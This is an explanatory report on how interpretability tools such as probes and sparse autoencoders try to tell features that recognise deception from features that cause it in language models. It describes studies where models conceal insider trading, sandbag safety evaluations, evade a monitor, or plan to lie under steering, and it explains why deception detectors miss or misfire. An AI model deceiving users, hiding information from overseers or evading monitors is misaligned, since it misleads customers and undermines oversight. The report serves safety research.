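# Telling features that recognise deception from features that cause it in language models

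## What it means for a feature to recognise deception or to cause it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Many researchers in the field hope to catch a language model deceiving its users or developers by examining its internal state, even when its text looks honest. They have found parts of that state that correlate with deception. It is harder to establish whether such a part registers deception somewhere in the conversation or helps to produce a deceptive answer.

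Suppose that a shop uses a language model to answer its customers. A customer asks whether the battery in a refurbished laptop is new. The stock record in the model's prompt lists the original battery, and the model answers that the battery is new. An auditor who inspects the model's internal state at that moment finds an active unit with the label "deception". The unit could be tracking any of these:

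- the topic of the text, since the customer mentioned a scam earlier on
- another person's lie, told by a previous seller about whom the customer complained
- an instruction to lie, which the shop wrote into the prompt
- the falsity of the model's own answer
- a plan to mislead the customer about the battery
- the step that selects "yes" over "no"

A unit that tracks the topic or the previous seller would also be active in an honest conversation. A unit that tracks the instruction would give the auditor reason to look at the shop. A unit that tracks the falsity of the answer would suggest that the model had the right information, but would not show whether the unit affected the choice of answer.

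### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a long vector of numbers called an activation. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, and how far an activation extends along it may indicate how strongly some concept is present. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, and researchers usually assume it corresponds to a direction.

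The word "feature" can be confusing because researchers use it for both an internal component of a model and a property of the input, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out. Philosophers distinguish the two as the vehicle of a representation and its content. An auditor who reports an active "deception feature" has observed a vehicle, but it is still a hypothesis that its content is deception.

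Two tools supply many of the candidates. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "honest" or "deceptive", from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such labels: it is a second network, which learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit is a latent and has its own direction. The SAE approximates an activation h as

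h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and fᵢ is the activity of that latent, which is zero for nearly all latents on any one token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about one, four and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

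A latent is only a candidate for a feature. It is labelled afterwards, often by another language model that describes the passages on which the latent is most active, and the label can be inexact. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) gives examples from transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Its ranking of deception-related latents by how often they occurred starts with "Obscuring information" (95 out of 100), "Negation and inability" (91) and "secrets/confidentiality" (86). Two latents for data privacy are also in the top ten. None of the ten labels mentions lying or deception, although "concealment and deception" appears in the full list. A bank's assistant that properly refuses to read out someone else's balance could plausibly activate several of these latents.

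### What counts as deception

In this report, a model deceives when it asserts something it represents as false so that someone comes to believe it. This working definition combines deceiving and lying, which philosophers separate. Williams and colleagues report the standard views that deceiving is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and lying is making a false statement that one does not believe. People can deceive without lying, for example by feinting in sport or leaving something out. The definition excludes such cases, though an auditor would care about omissions too.

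People disagree about whether a language model can assert anything and whether it has beliefs or intentions. Assertion is in doubt because jokes, fiction and role play contain falsehoods that nobody asserts. Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) think it is unclear whether the model is then trying to deceive or merely following an instruction to play a deceiver.

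"Represents as false" is used here in place of "believes to be false" because it is a weaker condition. It still excludes ordinary error, so a model that has simply misread the stock record is not being deceptive. But what a model represents as true can depend on the prompt. Smith and colleagues found prompts that appeared to change it, so an answer that contradicts the model's answer elsewhere might be honest in its own context.

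Intention is the hardest part of deception to establish. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by instinct. Tactical deception, such as a bluff at poker, depends on what the deceiver expects the other party to believe. Smith and colleagues want detectors to find this last kind. They discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This evades the monitor, but it could come from either a plan to conceal or a reflex to describe some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely, given how narrow the training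 was, but they would want an investigation before labelling the case.

An output that looks deceptive does not prove that a deceptive mechanism produced it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows this with a system controlled by two coin flips. One flip decides whether the system states that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system states that it will make the trade but does not admit this to the user. The transcript then looks deceptive, even though nothing in the mechanism depends on the truth or on anybody's beliefs.

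Language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution. Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B on questions about a record in the prompt. The sampling rule allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one in five sampled answers was false. Some of these false answers were drawn even though the truthful answer had a higher score. The same could have happened in the laptop example. If "no" had the higher score but the sampler drew "yes", the false answer was selected by a step outside the activations, so there is no feature for that step.

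### Two kinds of evidence

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published large dictionaries that included latents for lying, secrecy, power-seeking and "treacherous turns". They were not surprised to find these latents, because the text on which a language model trains is full of stories of betrayal. They cautioned against inferring much from the latents' existence, since there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". The passages that most strongly activated the latent for treacherous turns support this caution. One of them was a complaint about internet platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate their market.

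The problem in its present form comes from a January 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues. They distinguished features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it, and said that methods for reliably telling the two apart may be hard to develop. A mechanism here is a part of the model's learned computation, carried out by its parameters, that turns some activations into others. A feature can be the input or output of a mechanism. A feature causes deception if its activity helps produce the model's own deceptive output.

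Recognition is a matter of how a feature's activity varies with a concept. Write f for the activity of the feature, and let C be 1 on inputs where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. Over a given set of inputs, the feature recognises the concept if its average activity E is higher when the concept is present:

E(f | C = 1) > E(f | C = 0)

The concept must be specific, because a feature may recognise that someone in the text is lying without recognising that the model's own answer is a lie, or vice versa. To check for recognition, an auditor needs activations and correctly labelled inputs.

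Causation is a matter of what the model would do if the feature took another value. Let Y be 1 when the model's answer is deceptive. The feature helps to cause deception on an input x if

P(Y = 1 | x, do(f = a)) > P(Y = 1 | x, do(f = b))

Here a is the feature's value on x without intervention, and b is a comparison value, such as the feature's usual value during honest answers. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the value from outside, for instance by steering or ablation, and lets the later layers compute from that value.

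What an intervention shows depends on the value the latent is set to. Templeton and colleagues looked for evidence that the concept is reliably present when a latent is active, and that intervening on the latent produces the relevant behaviour. When they forced the secrecy latent to five times its observed maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user. This shows that the latent can produce deception at an extreme value, but not what it does at ordinary values.

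A feature can predict deception perfectly without causing any of it. Suppose a model has a thousand conversations about laptops with used batteries, and in half of them the shop's prompt instructs it to call every battery new. The instruction activates a feature and, along a separate path through the network, produces the false answer. The feature is then active in exactly the 500 conversations in which the model deceives, but if an experimenter sets it to zero in those conversations, the model still gives the false answer in all of them.

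| | Changing the feature changes whether the model deceives | Changing the feature makes no difference to whether the model deceives |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity varies with deception** | A feature for "this claim is false and the customer will believe it", which later layers use to choose the answer | A feature for lying, active while the model truthfully summarises a story about a fraud |
| **Activity does not vary with deception** | A feature for the shop's sales target, equally active in honest and deceptive answers, without which the deceptive ones stop | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |

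The examples are invented, except for the bridge, for which Templeton and colleagues found a latent. Sharkey and colleagues argue for going ahead with imperfect methods, since a correlational method that flags both recognisers and causes can still help to catch the causes. This holds for causes that vary with deception, but a search for correlates would miss the sales-target feature, which is just as active when the model is honest.

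### Information carried and information used

Philosophers of mind developed a similar distinction while studying what makes an internal state represent something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies their work to language models. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

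Recognition corresponds to the information criterion. The misrepresentation criterion helps separate lies from mistakes. Suppose a model has a feature that represents the falsity of its own statements, and the feature stays inactive while the model repeats a false claim from an outdated stock record. The feature then misrepresents the claim as true, and the model has made a mistake without lying.

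A system can carry information without using it. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish representations that carry information, those that carry it in a form the system could use, and those the system does use. They describe a person who watches a field of moving dots and judges its overall direction. Many states of the person's nervous system carry information about the direction of individual dots or clusters, but perhaps only a few of them affect the judgment. A successful decoder shows that information is present in an accessible form, but the state that carries it may still have no effect on behaviour.

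Evidence that a model uses a latent also leaves open what the latent represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the capture of prey, but Baker and colleagues note that biologists still debate what exactly the region represents. Similarly, an auditor who changes a latent and sees the deception stop knows that the latent had an effect, but it might have represented the sales target rather than deception.

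The requirement of use also applies to the beliefs involved in deception. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, argue that a state that carries information about truth counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. They later treated this as a matter of degree. On their view, a probe's ability to detect from the activations that a statement is false is not enough to show that the model believes the statement is false.

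*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion and objects to tying representation to a particular task. If what a model represents depends on the task, claims about representation become less general and explain less. This is a drawback for a theory of language models, but an auditor wants to know about particular answers. A latent that affects the answer about the battery may have no effect when the model summarises a crime novel.

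### When a recogniser helps to deceive

A single feature can have both roles. Tactical deception depends on what the other person knows, so a model that deceives in this way needs some internal state that registers whether a lie would be believed. That state recognises an opportunity to deceive and also helps cause the deception.

An experiment by Shkolnikov suggests that current models have states of this kind. The prompt cast the model as Alpha, a trading system that had acted on a tip about a merger. Alpha then had to say whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, Amy, the manager who would receive the report, knew nothing of the tip. In the other, she had already received the message containing the tip. Concealing it brought no financial advantage in either version. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when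 Amy did not know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

The differences behind those averages depended strongly on how the questions were worded. They were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. A follow-up on the exact wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

Shkolnikov varied prompts but did not search for features, so the experiment does not show where the relevant states are. They must exist, because a change in the prompt can affect the answer only through the activations. They may encode Amy's knowledge, or something about the sentences that describe it.

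If these states do encode Amy's knowledge, they would also be useful in honest conversation, where a model has to judge what a listener still needs to hear. An auditor who found them there would correctly call them recognisers, but in the exchange with Amy they help to cause concealment. "Recognising" and "causing" therefore describe what a feature does in a given computation, so neither is a permanent label for a latent. In the laptop case, the auditor has to find out what the active latent contributed to that answer, and whether the model would have told the customer the truth if the latent's value had been different.

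## Why probes and sparse autoencoders do not separate the two

A probe or a sparse autoencoder may show the auditor that a feature correlated with deception is active in the laptop conversation, but neither tool measures what that feature contributed to the answer. This limitation comes from what researchers train the tools to do.

### The two objectives

Take one layer of the model and let hᵢ be its activation on passage i. To train a probe, a researcher gives each passage a label yᵢ, which is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. The most common kind of linear probe, logistic regression, has a weight vector w and a constant b, and turns each activation into a probability of deception:

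pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b)))

Training searches for the w and b that minimise the average classification error over N passages:

L_probe = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

An SAE has a decoder, which computes the weighted sum of latent directions given earlier, and an encoder, which sets the activities f in that sum. Write ĥ for the decoder's reconstruction and b_dec for its constant. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write the encoder as

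f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

where W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

L_SAE = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

The penalty here is an L1 penalty, the sum of all the activities, and λ sets its weight. Some SAEs limit the number of active latents instead. The directions normally have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by lengthening every direction and shrinking every activity.

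Both formulas use only activations from the chosen layer, plus the labels for the probe. Neither formula includes the later layers, which turn the activation into an answer.

In the earlier example of a thousand conversations about laptops, the shop's prompt instructs the model in half of them to call every battery new. A probe at some layer finds the feature for this instruction and classifies all thousand correctly. If we delete every later weight that reads the feature, the feature can no longer affect anything the model does. The activations at that layer have not changed, though, so a new probe trained on the same conversations and labels would be identical to the old one. An SAE retrained from the same random starting values would also be unchanged.

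This holds only while the text and the labels stay fixed. If the altered model wrote new answers and a researcher labelled them, the labels might change, and so might a probe trained on them. The labels would then reflect how often the model lied, but still not which feature made it lie.

Training shaped the model's early layers through their effect on its output, so what those layers compute is probably useful for something, which gives some indirect reason to expect the directions to matter. But Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that an SAE may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about that of the network's computation. The same caution applies to probes. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that researchers used probes between 2016 and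 2019 to compile a large catalogue of the information in activations. Sharkey and colleagues, however, would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

### A probe on two features

A small invented example shows how both tools can mix a recogniser with a cause. Suppose that the activation has two axes at right angles:

- r is 1 when deception is present in the text, and 0 otherwise
- c is 1 when the model is about to deceive, and 0 otherwise

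Suppose also that later layers use c to produce the false answer, and use r only for other tasks, such as summarising.

A researcher trains a probe on 50 honest passages that have nothing to do with deception (r = 0, c = 0) and 50 in which the model is about to lie (r = 1, c = 1). Only the sum of the probe's weights on r and c affects its scores on these passages, so the labels cannot determine how the weight is divided between them. Logistic regression usually includes a small penalty on large weights, which makes the two weights equal. The probe's direction then lies halfway between the recogniser and the cause. On an honest summary of a story about fraud (r = 1, c = 0), the probe gives a 50% probability of deception.

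The researcher can fix this by adding such summaries to the training set with the label "honest", which moves the weight onto c. Careful contrasts like this are worth making, but they cannot help if a third axis copies c and no later layer reads it. The copy is active in exactly the same passages as c, so no labelling of passages can favour the cause over its copy.

Reliable labels are also scarce. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the necessary examples that they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Sharkey and colleagues see a considerable risk that a probe will find accidental correlations in the training set, because an activation has thousands of dimensions. They recommend testing probes on data that differs from the training data in ways that matter for the task.

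### An SAE on the same two features

An SAE needs no labels, so one might hope that it would find r and c separately. Take 100 passages in which r is always on, and let c be on in 10 of them. In the rest of the training text neither is on. (If r were on everywhere, the SAE could store it in the constant b_dec and would not need a latent for it.) Two dictionaries can rebuild all these activations perfectly:

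| Dictionary | Penalty in the 90 passages with r alone | Penalty in the 10 passages with r and c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for r, one for c | 90 × 1 | 10 × 2 | 110 |
| One latent for r, one for r and c together | 90 × 1 | 10 × 1.414 | 104.1 |

The figure 1.414 is the square root of 2, the length of the activation when both features are on. A single latent of length 1 that points midway between r and c needs that much activity to reconstruct the activation. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the one that mixes the recogniser with the cause has the lower loss because its sparsity penalty is lower.

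No dictionary does better than the mixed one, because when several unit-length directions add up to a vector, their activities must sum to at least the length of that vector, and the mixed dictionary reaches this minimum on every passage. It is also preferred when the numbers in the example change. If c is on in a share p of the passages, mixing saves an average of 0.586p per passage, which is positive however rare the deception is. Mixing saves even more if the SAE penalises the number of active latents, because the total then falls from 110 to 100.

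The encoder of the mixed dictionary can compute its two latents as

f₁ = ReLU(r − c)

f₂ = 1.414 × c

The latent that seems to mean "deception is present in the text" is therefore inactive in the 10 passages where the model is about to deceive, and an auditor who relied on it would miss all of them. The other latent is active in exactly those 10 passages, so it would work very well as a detector. But its direction contains as much of r as of c, so switching it off removes both features. If the lie then stops, the auditor cannot tell which feature's removal stopped it.

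This calculation does not depend on what the later layers do. If they used r but not c, the totals would still be 110 and 104.1. The result depends on c occurring only together with r. If the model sometimes deceived in passages where r was off, the SAE would also need a latent for c alone to reconstruct those activations.

### Absorption and splitting

Chanin and colleagues call this effect feature absorption. It arises when two features form a hierarchy, so that the more specific one is never on without the more general one. They demonstrated it with four artificial features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. They then changed one feature so that it was on only when another, more frequent feature was also on. The latent for the frequent feature stopped responding whenever the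 rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent came to represent the directions of both features. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

They looked for the same effect in real language models using the first letters of words, where the correct label is never in doubt. In an SAE on an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, one latent appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as aligned as the main latent with the direction that a probe had found for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

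When Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for "short", the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. They then removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction and repeated the test, and the large effect disappeared. So the latent for "short" had also been carrying the information about the letter, which its label would not have suggested.

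That last step required a reliable direction for the general feature, which came from a probe with perfect labels. To remove the recogniser from a mixed deception latent, an auditor would need an equally reliable direction for "deception is present in the text", but labels for deception are much less certain than labels for first letters.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds that others had published. It was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries, but tuning size or sparsity did not remove it. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where a single latent takes over and the main latents do not activate at all. They name deceptive behaviour as a case where a latent's failure to activate would matter, but they measured spelling in small models, so how often absorption affects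 deception latents in a large model is unknown. It could still affect them, because absorption needs only a hierarchy of features and a sparsity penalty, and "the model is about to lie because the prompt told it to" is plausibly a special case of "the text mentions lying".

They suggest a possible warning sign, which is that the encoder and decoder of a latent in an absorbed pair do not match. In the example above, the encoder of the mixed latent responds only to c, while its decoder writes both r and c. A mismatch could have other causes, so it would be a reason to look more closely rather than proof of absorption.

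Feature splitting is a related effect, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens that start with a capital "L" and with a small "l". This can be harmless, since the two latents together still cover the letter. A larger dictionary might similarly split a deception latent into latents for fraud, white lies and instructions to lie. Some of these might distinguish the model's own lies from other people's. But the splits follow differences between activations, so a latent for the model's own lies could still recognise them without affecting them.

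Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct answer to how finely a network should be split. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without treating one level as the true one. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition of a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. By that standard, a dictionary that merges r and c could be good for sorting texts by topic but would be poor for an auditor who wants to know why the model lied.

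### Active latents and active mechanisms

Even if an SAE recovered every feature on its own axis, the auditor would know which latents were active in the laptop conversation but not which computations used them. Sharkey and colleagues write that current sparse dictionaries identify "active latents, but not active mechanisms, which are implemented by network parameters".

A single artificial neuron shows the difference. Let f be 1 when the prompt contains the shop's instruction to call every battery new, and let k be 1 when the customer asks about the battery. A neuron in the next layer computes

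m = ReLU(f + k − 1)

and pushes the answer towards "yes, it is new". If a customer asks about opening hours, f is 1 and k is 0, so m is 0 and the instruction has no effect. If the customer asks about the battery, f and k are both 1, so m is 1 and the model lies. An SAE on the first layer reports the same activity for the instruction latent in both conversations. It also reports k, but the fact that f and k act together, and act only together, is contained in the neuron's weights.

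The auditor could train a second SAE on the next layer, and it might well find a latent for m. The auditor would have a list of active latents for each layer, but would still have to work out how the latents in the first produce those in the second. Sharkey and colleagues describe this analysis as laborious, compute-intensive or dependent on the choice of dataset. Transcoders and attribution methods are meant to trace the connections, and parameter decomposition is meant to divide up the weights themselves.

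The same gap makes labels unreliable, because the passages that most strongly activate a latent do not show how the model uses it. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in his 2024 LessWrong essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, he found several latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. When he looked at the passages that activated them most across the whole dataset, many appeared to have a narrower meaning. A label based only on those passages would not have described what the latent did in the sentences he was studying.

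He also compares a network to a computer program that uses a counter to run a loop. The program can't work without the counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so someone who looked only at those would struggle to name it. A feature that helps cause deception could be similar. The passages that activate it most strongly might have no obvious theme, in which case a search for latents labelled "deception" would miss it.

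### What a dictionary can leave out

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and a cause of deception may lie in the part it fails to rebuild. To measure the loss, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. When GPT-4 ran on its reconstructions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions lowered performance by 10% when the SAE was trained on data from the task, and by 40% when it was trained on general text. Other researchers have found that a linear formula can predict much of the error from the activation, so the error contains structure that the SAE has missed, as well as noise.

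Published scores can make these losses look smaller than they are. The usual measure is the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, although both look the same on an ordinary graph. Capturing only half of the features, or even a tenth, might change the loss by a small fraction of a unit. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary includes a particular rare feature.

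The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had them. Deception could be even harder to capture, because a model that seldom lies provides few examples. In the example with r and c, leaving out c adds an error of 1 for each passage where c is on. If c is on in 10 passages out of a million, the total error is only 10, so an SAE with a limited number of latents will do better to use one for a more common feature.

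A single latent sometimes tracks a concept very well. One study found a latent that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the dataset's official labels did. More often, according to Sharkey and colleagues, no small set of latents corresponds to the concept a user needs. The dictionary may be too small or its training text too narrow. Or the SAE may be working as intended, and the model's concepts may differ from the user's.

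### Deception without a feature of its own

Lewis Smith's essay takes this last possibility further. He distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything they compute with as directions. He thinks the weak hypothesis is well supported and the strong one is probably false. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can represent something tacitly, through its overall behaviour, without any part of it standing for that thing.

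The clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which may play move A over move B because a long search through possible continuations gave A the better average result. The search has in a sense established that A is better, but the reasons may not be stored in any one place, since they are spread over the whole search. The program must store its choice somewhere before it can make the move, but as Lewis Smith notes, this represents the decision and not the reasons for it.

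Something similar could happen in the laptop conversation. One feature might make answers that lead to a sale more likely, another might make the tone more cheerful, and a third might make the answer shorter, which leaves no room for a qualification. None of them would be a deception feature, because all three are active in many honest conversations and the model gives the false answer only when they combine. A probe might detect their combined effect in favour of "yes", but this would be close to reading the answer itself.

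Angelou and Smith (2025) apply the argument directly to deception in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*. Calling a model deceptive attributes beliefs and intentions to it, while interpretability describes its algorithms, and they think it is unclear how the two descriptions are related. Deception might correspond to one internal variable, be built out of simpler states, or be implemented in several overlapping ways. In the hardest case, it would emerge from the system as a whole and have no specific location. They compare looking for one to touring the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asking to see the university, an example from Gilbert Ryle. They propose studying abilities that strategic deception requires, such as modelling the user and concealing reasoning, in the hope that some of these have simpler correlates.

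The main reply is that linear methods often work. The best-known example is refusal. In several chat models, a single direction strongly affects whether the model refuses a harmful request. In the comments on the post, one reader argued that such cases show that progress is possible without a general theory, and another expected partial detectors to have great practical value. Angelou and Smith largely accepted this, but objected to the assumption that every state of interest must have a direction like the one for refusal. Smith also conceded that a supervised probe for some undesirable behaviour might not require solving their problem, although someone would still have to define lying to label the examples.

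The exchange then turned to a narrower plan, detecting when a model believes one thing and says another. If this worked, it would catch every deliberate lie, even if deception had no feature of its own. Smith doubted it would be as easy as it sounds. A model might have a readable state for "Paris is the capital of France" but none for "this safeguard is adequate". It might also say whatever the user wants to hear without tracking whether it is true. The laptop model would then call the battery new because customers like new batteries, and it would have no contradicting belief to detect. That answer falls outside the definition of deception used here, but it would mislead the customer just as much.

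Neither text presents a language model that deceives in this diffuse way, so the argument shows only that such a model is possible. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Lewis Smith thinks that searching for explicit features may be perfectly adequate for finding examples of worrying behaviour. Such a search cannot support the claim that a model is safe because its catalogue of features contains nothing dangerous, since that claim depends on the strong hypothesis. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident, and that SAEs had proved more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

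### Training a dictionary on the model's output

Braun and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy for the missing term in the SAE objective. Their end-to-end SAE also replaces an activation with a reconstruction, but its training compares what the model outputs before and after the replacement. In its simplest form the objective is

L_e2e = KL(p ‖ p̂) + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

where p is the original model's probability distribution over the next token and p̂ is the distribution when the later layers receive the reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p̂ departs from p and is zero when they are equal. Braun and colleagues report that these SAEs explain more of the model's performance than standard ones while using fewer latents, both in total and at any one time, and are no harder to interpret.

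This objective does depend on the later layers. If an experimenter deletes every weight that reads a feature and retrains the SAE, the latent for that feature no longer improves the match between the outputs, so the sparsity penalty removes it. Suppose the later layers in the example with r and c do not use r. A standard SAE still rebuilds both features, with a loss of 104.1, while an end-to-end SAE needs only a latent for c, with a loss of 10.

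In practice the later layers will usually make some use of a recogniser. A model needs to register deception to summarise a crime novel or to respond sympathetically to a customer who has been cheated, so r affects some of its outputs and the SAE has to keep it. If r and c both affect the output in the 10 passages where they occur together, the penalties are again 110 for separate latents and 104.1 for mixed ones. The end-to-end objective then favours merging them as much as the standard one does.

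Rare behaviour remains a difficulty too, because training averages the divergence over a large body of text, and an occasional lie contributes little to the average. The later layers could also arrive at the same output probabilities from the reconstruction by different steps. An end-to-end latent comes with better evidence that the model uses it for something, but the auditor must examine the conversation itself to learn whether the model uses the latent to tell the customer that the battery is new.

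## What deception detectors have been shown to detect

Since 2025, researchers have tested many deception detectors on real language models, and most score well on at least some test sets. Comparing a detector's scores across test sets helps narrow down which property it picked up, though a high score alone does not identify that property.

### How to build a deception probe

Much of this work starts from a design that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research published in February 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. The procedure has five steps, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026):

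1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, and present it as the model's own answer. Do this twice, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activation at one layer for every token of the answer except the last five. The recording then stops at a point like "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false.
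3. Train a logistic regression on these activations to predict which of the two instructions the model received.
4. To score a new response, apply the probe to its tokens and average the results.
5. Choose a threshold above which a response counts as deceptive. For a false-positive rate of 1%, one honest response in a hundred may exceed it.

If the response has T tokens with activations h₁ to h_T, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant, the score is

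s = (1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b)

Averaging makes the score steadier but can hide a short lie in a long answer. Suppose the model's answer about the laptop has 100 tokens. The ten that claim the battery is new score 5 each, and the other 90 score −1. The average is −0.4, so the answer looks slightly honest. A detector that used the highest token score would catch the lie, but it could also flag an honest answer because of a single high-scoring token.

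Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations ("sandbagging") or played a deceptive role. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. They reported AUROCs above 0.96 on sets such as insider trading and sandbagging, and said the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%, as they report in *Did you lie?*. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the probe may still rank deceptive responses above honest ones reliably.

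The researchers supply the words of each answer in the training data, and these are the same after both instructions, so the model never decides to lie. Natarajan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the probe cannot learn from the content of the answer and has to learn from the intent that the instruction creates. But the probe could also have learned to recognise the instruction itself.

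### The instruction or the lie

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) came across a way to compare these explanations. Kumar asked four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, a thousand factual questions under an honest prompt and under a prompt that demanded false answers. The models often answered correctly even under the deceptive prompt, so between 29% and 41% of their responses to it may have contained no lie.

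Kumar kept these responses and scored them separately. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had told the truth despite the prompt. For the largest model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The probe therefore detected that the model was working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not it lied. Kumar notes that this could reflect an intent to deceive or simply the type of prompt. If it reflects intent, the model must have intended to lie even when it went on to give the right answer.

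In the laptop shop example, a probe that recognises the instruction could flag an honest reply about opening hours as strongly as the false claim about the battery. The auditor could learn of the instruction without a probe, by reading the prompt.

Kumar's probes also depended on writing style. The probes for the largest model did no better than chance when it had to answer like a pirate, in formal prose or in six other styles. When Kumar added four of these styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four rose to 0.983. So the original probe had relied on something that held only for plain answers, and more varied data removed most of that dependence. The deceptive examples still came from deceptive prompts, though, so this did not show whether the probe detected the instruction to deceive or the lie itself.

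A model may be less certain about its next token when it lies, and a probe might detect that uncertainty instead of the deception. He did rule out this explanation, since removing the part of the score that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

The choice of instructions used in training also greatly affects how well a probe performs. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of instructions, factual statements, layers and rules for selecting tokens. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of statements for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

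These percentages describe differences between probes, so they do not mean that 70.6% of what a probe detects is the instruction. A new pair of instructions could improve a probe by bringing out a better representation of intent, or by resembling the prompts in the test set. Natarajan and colleagues favour the first explanation. They also cite earlier work in which probes of this kind often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. One investigation concluded that such a probe mainly separated factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

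### Different kinds of lie

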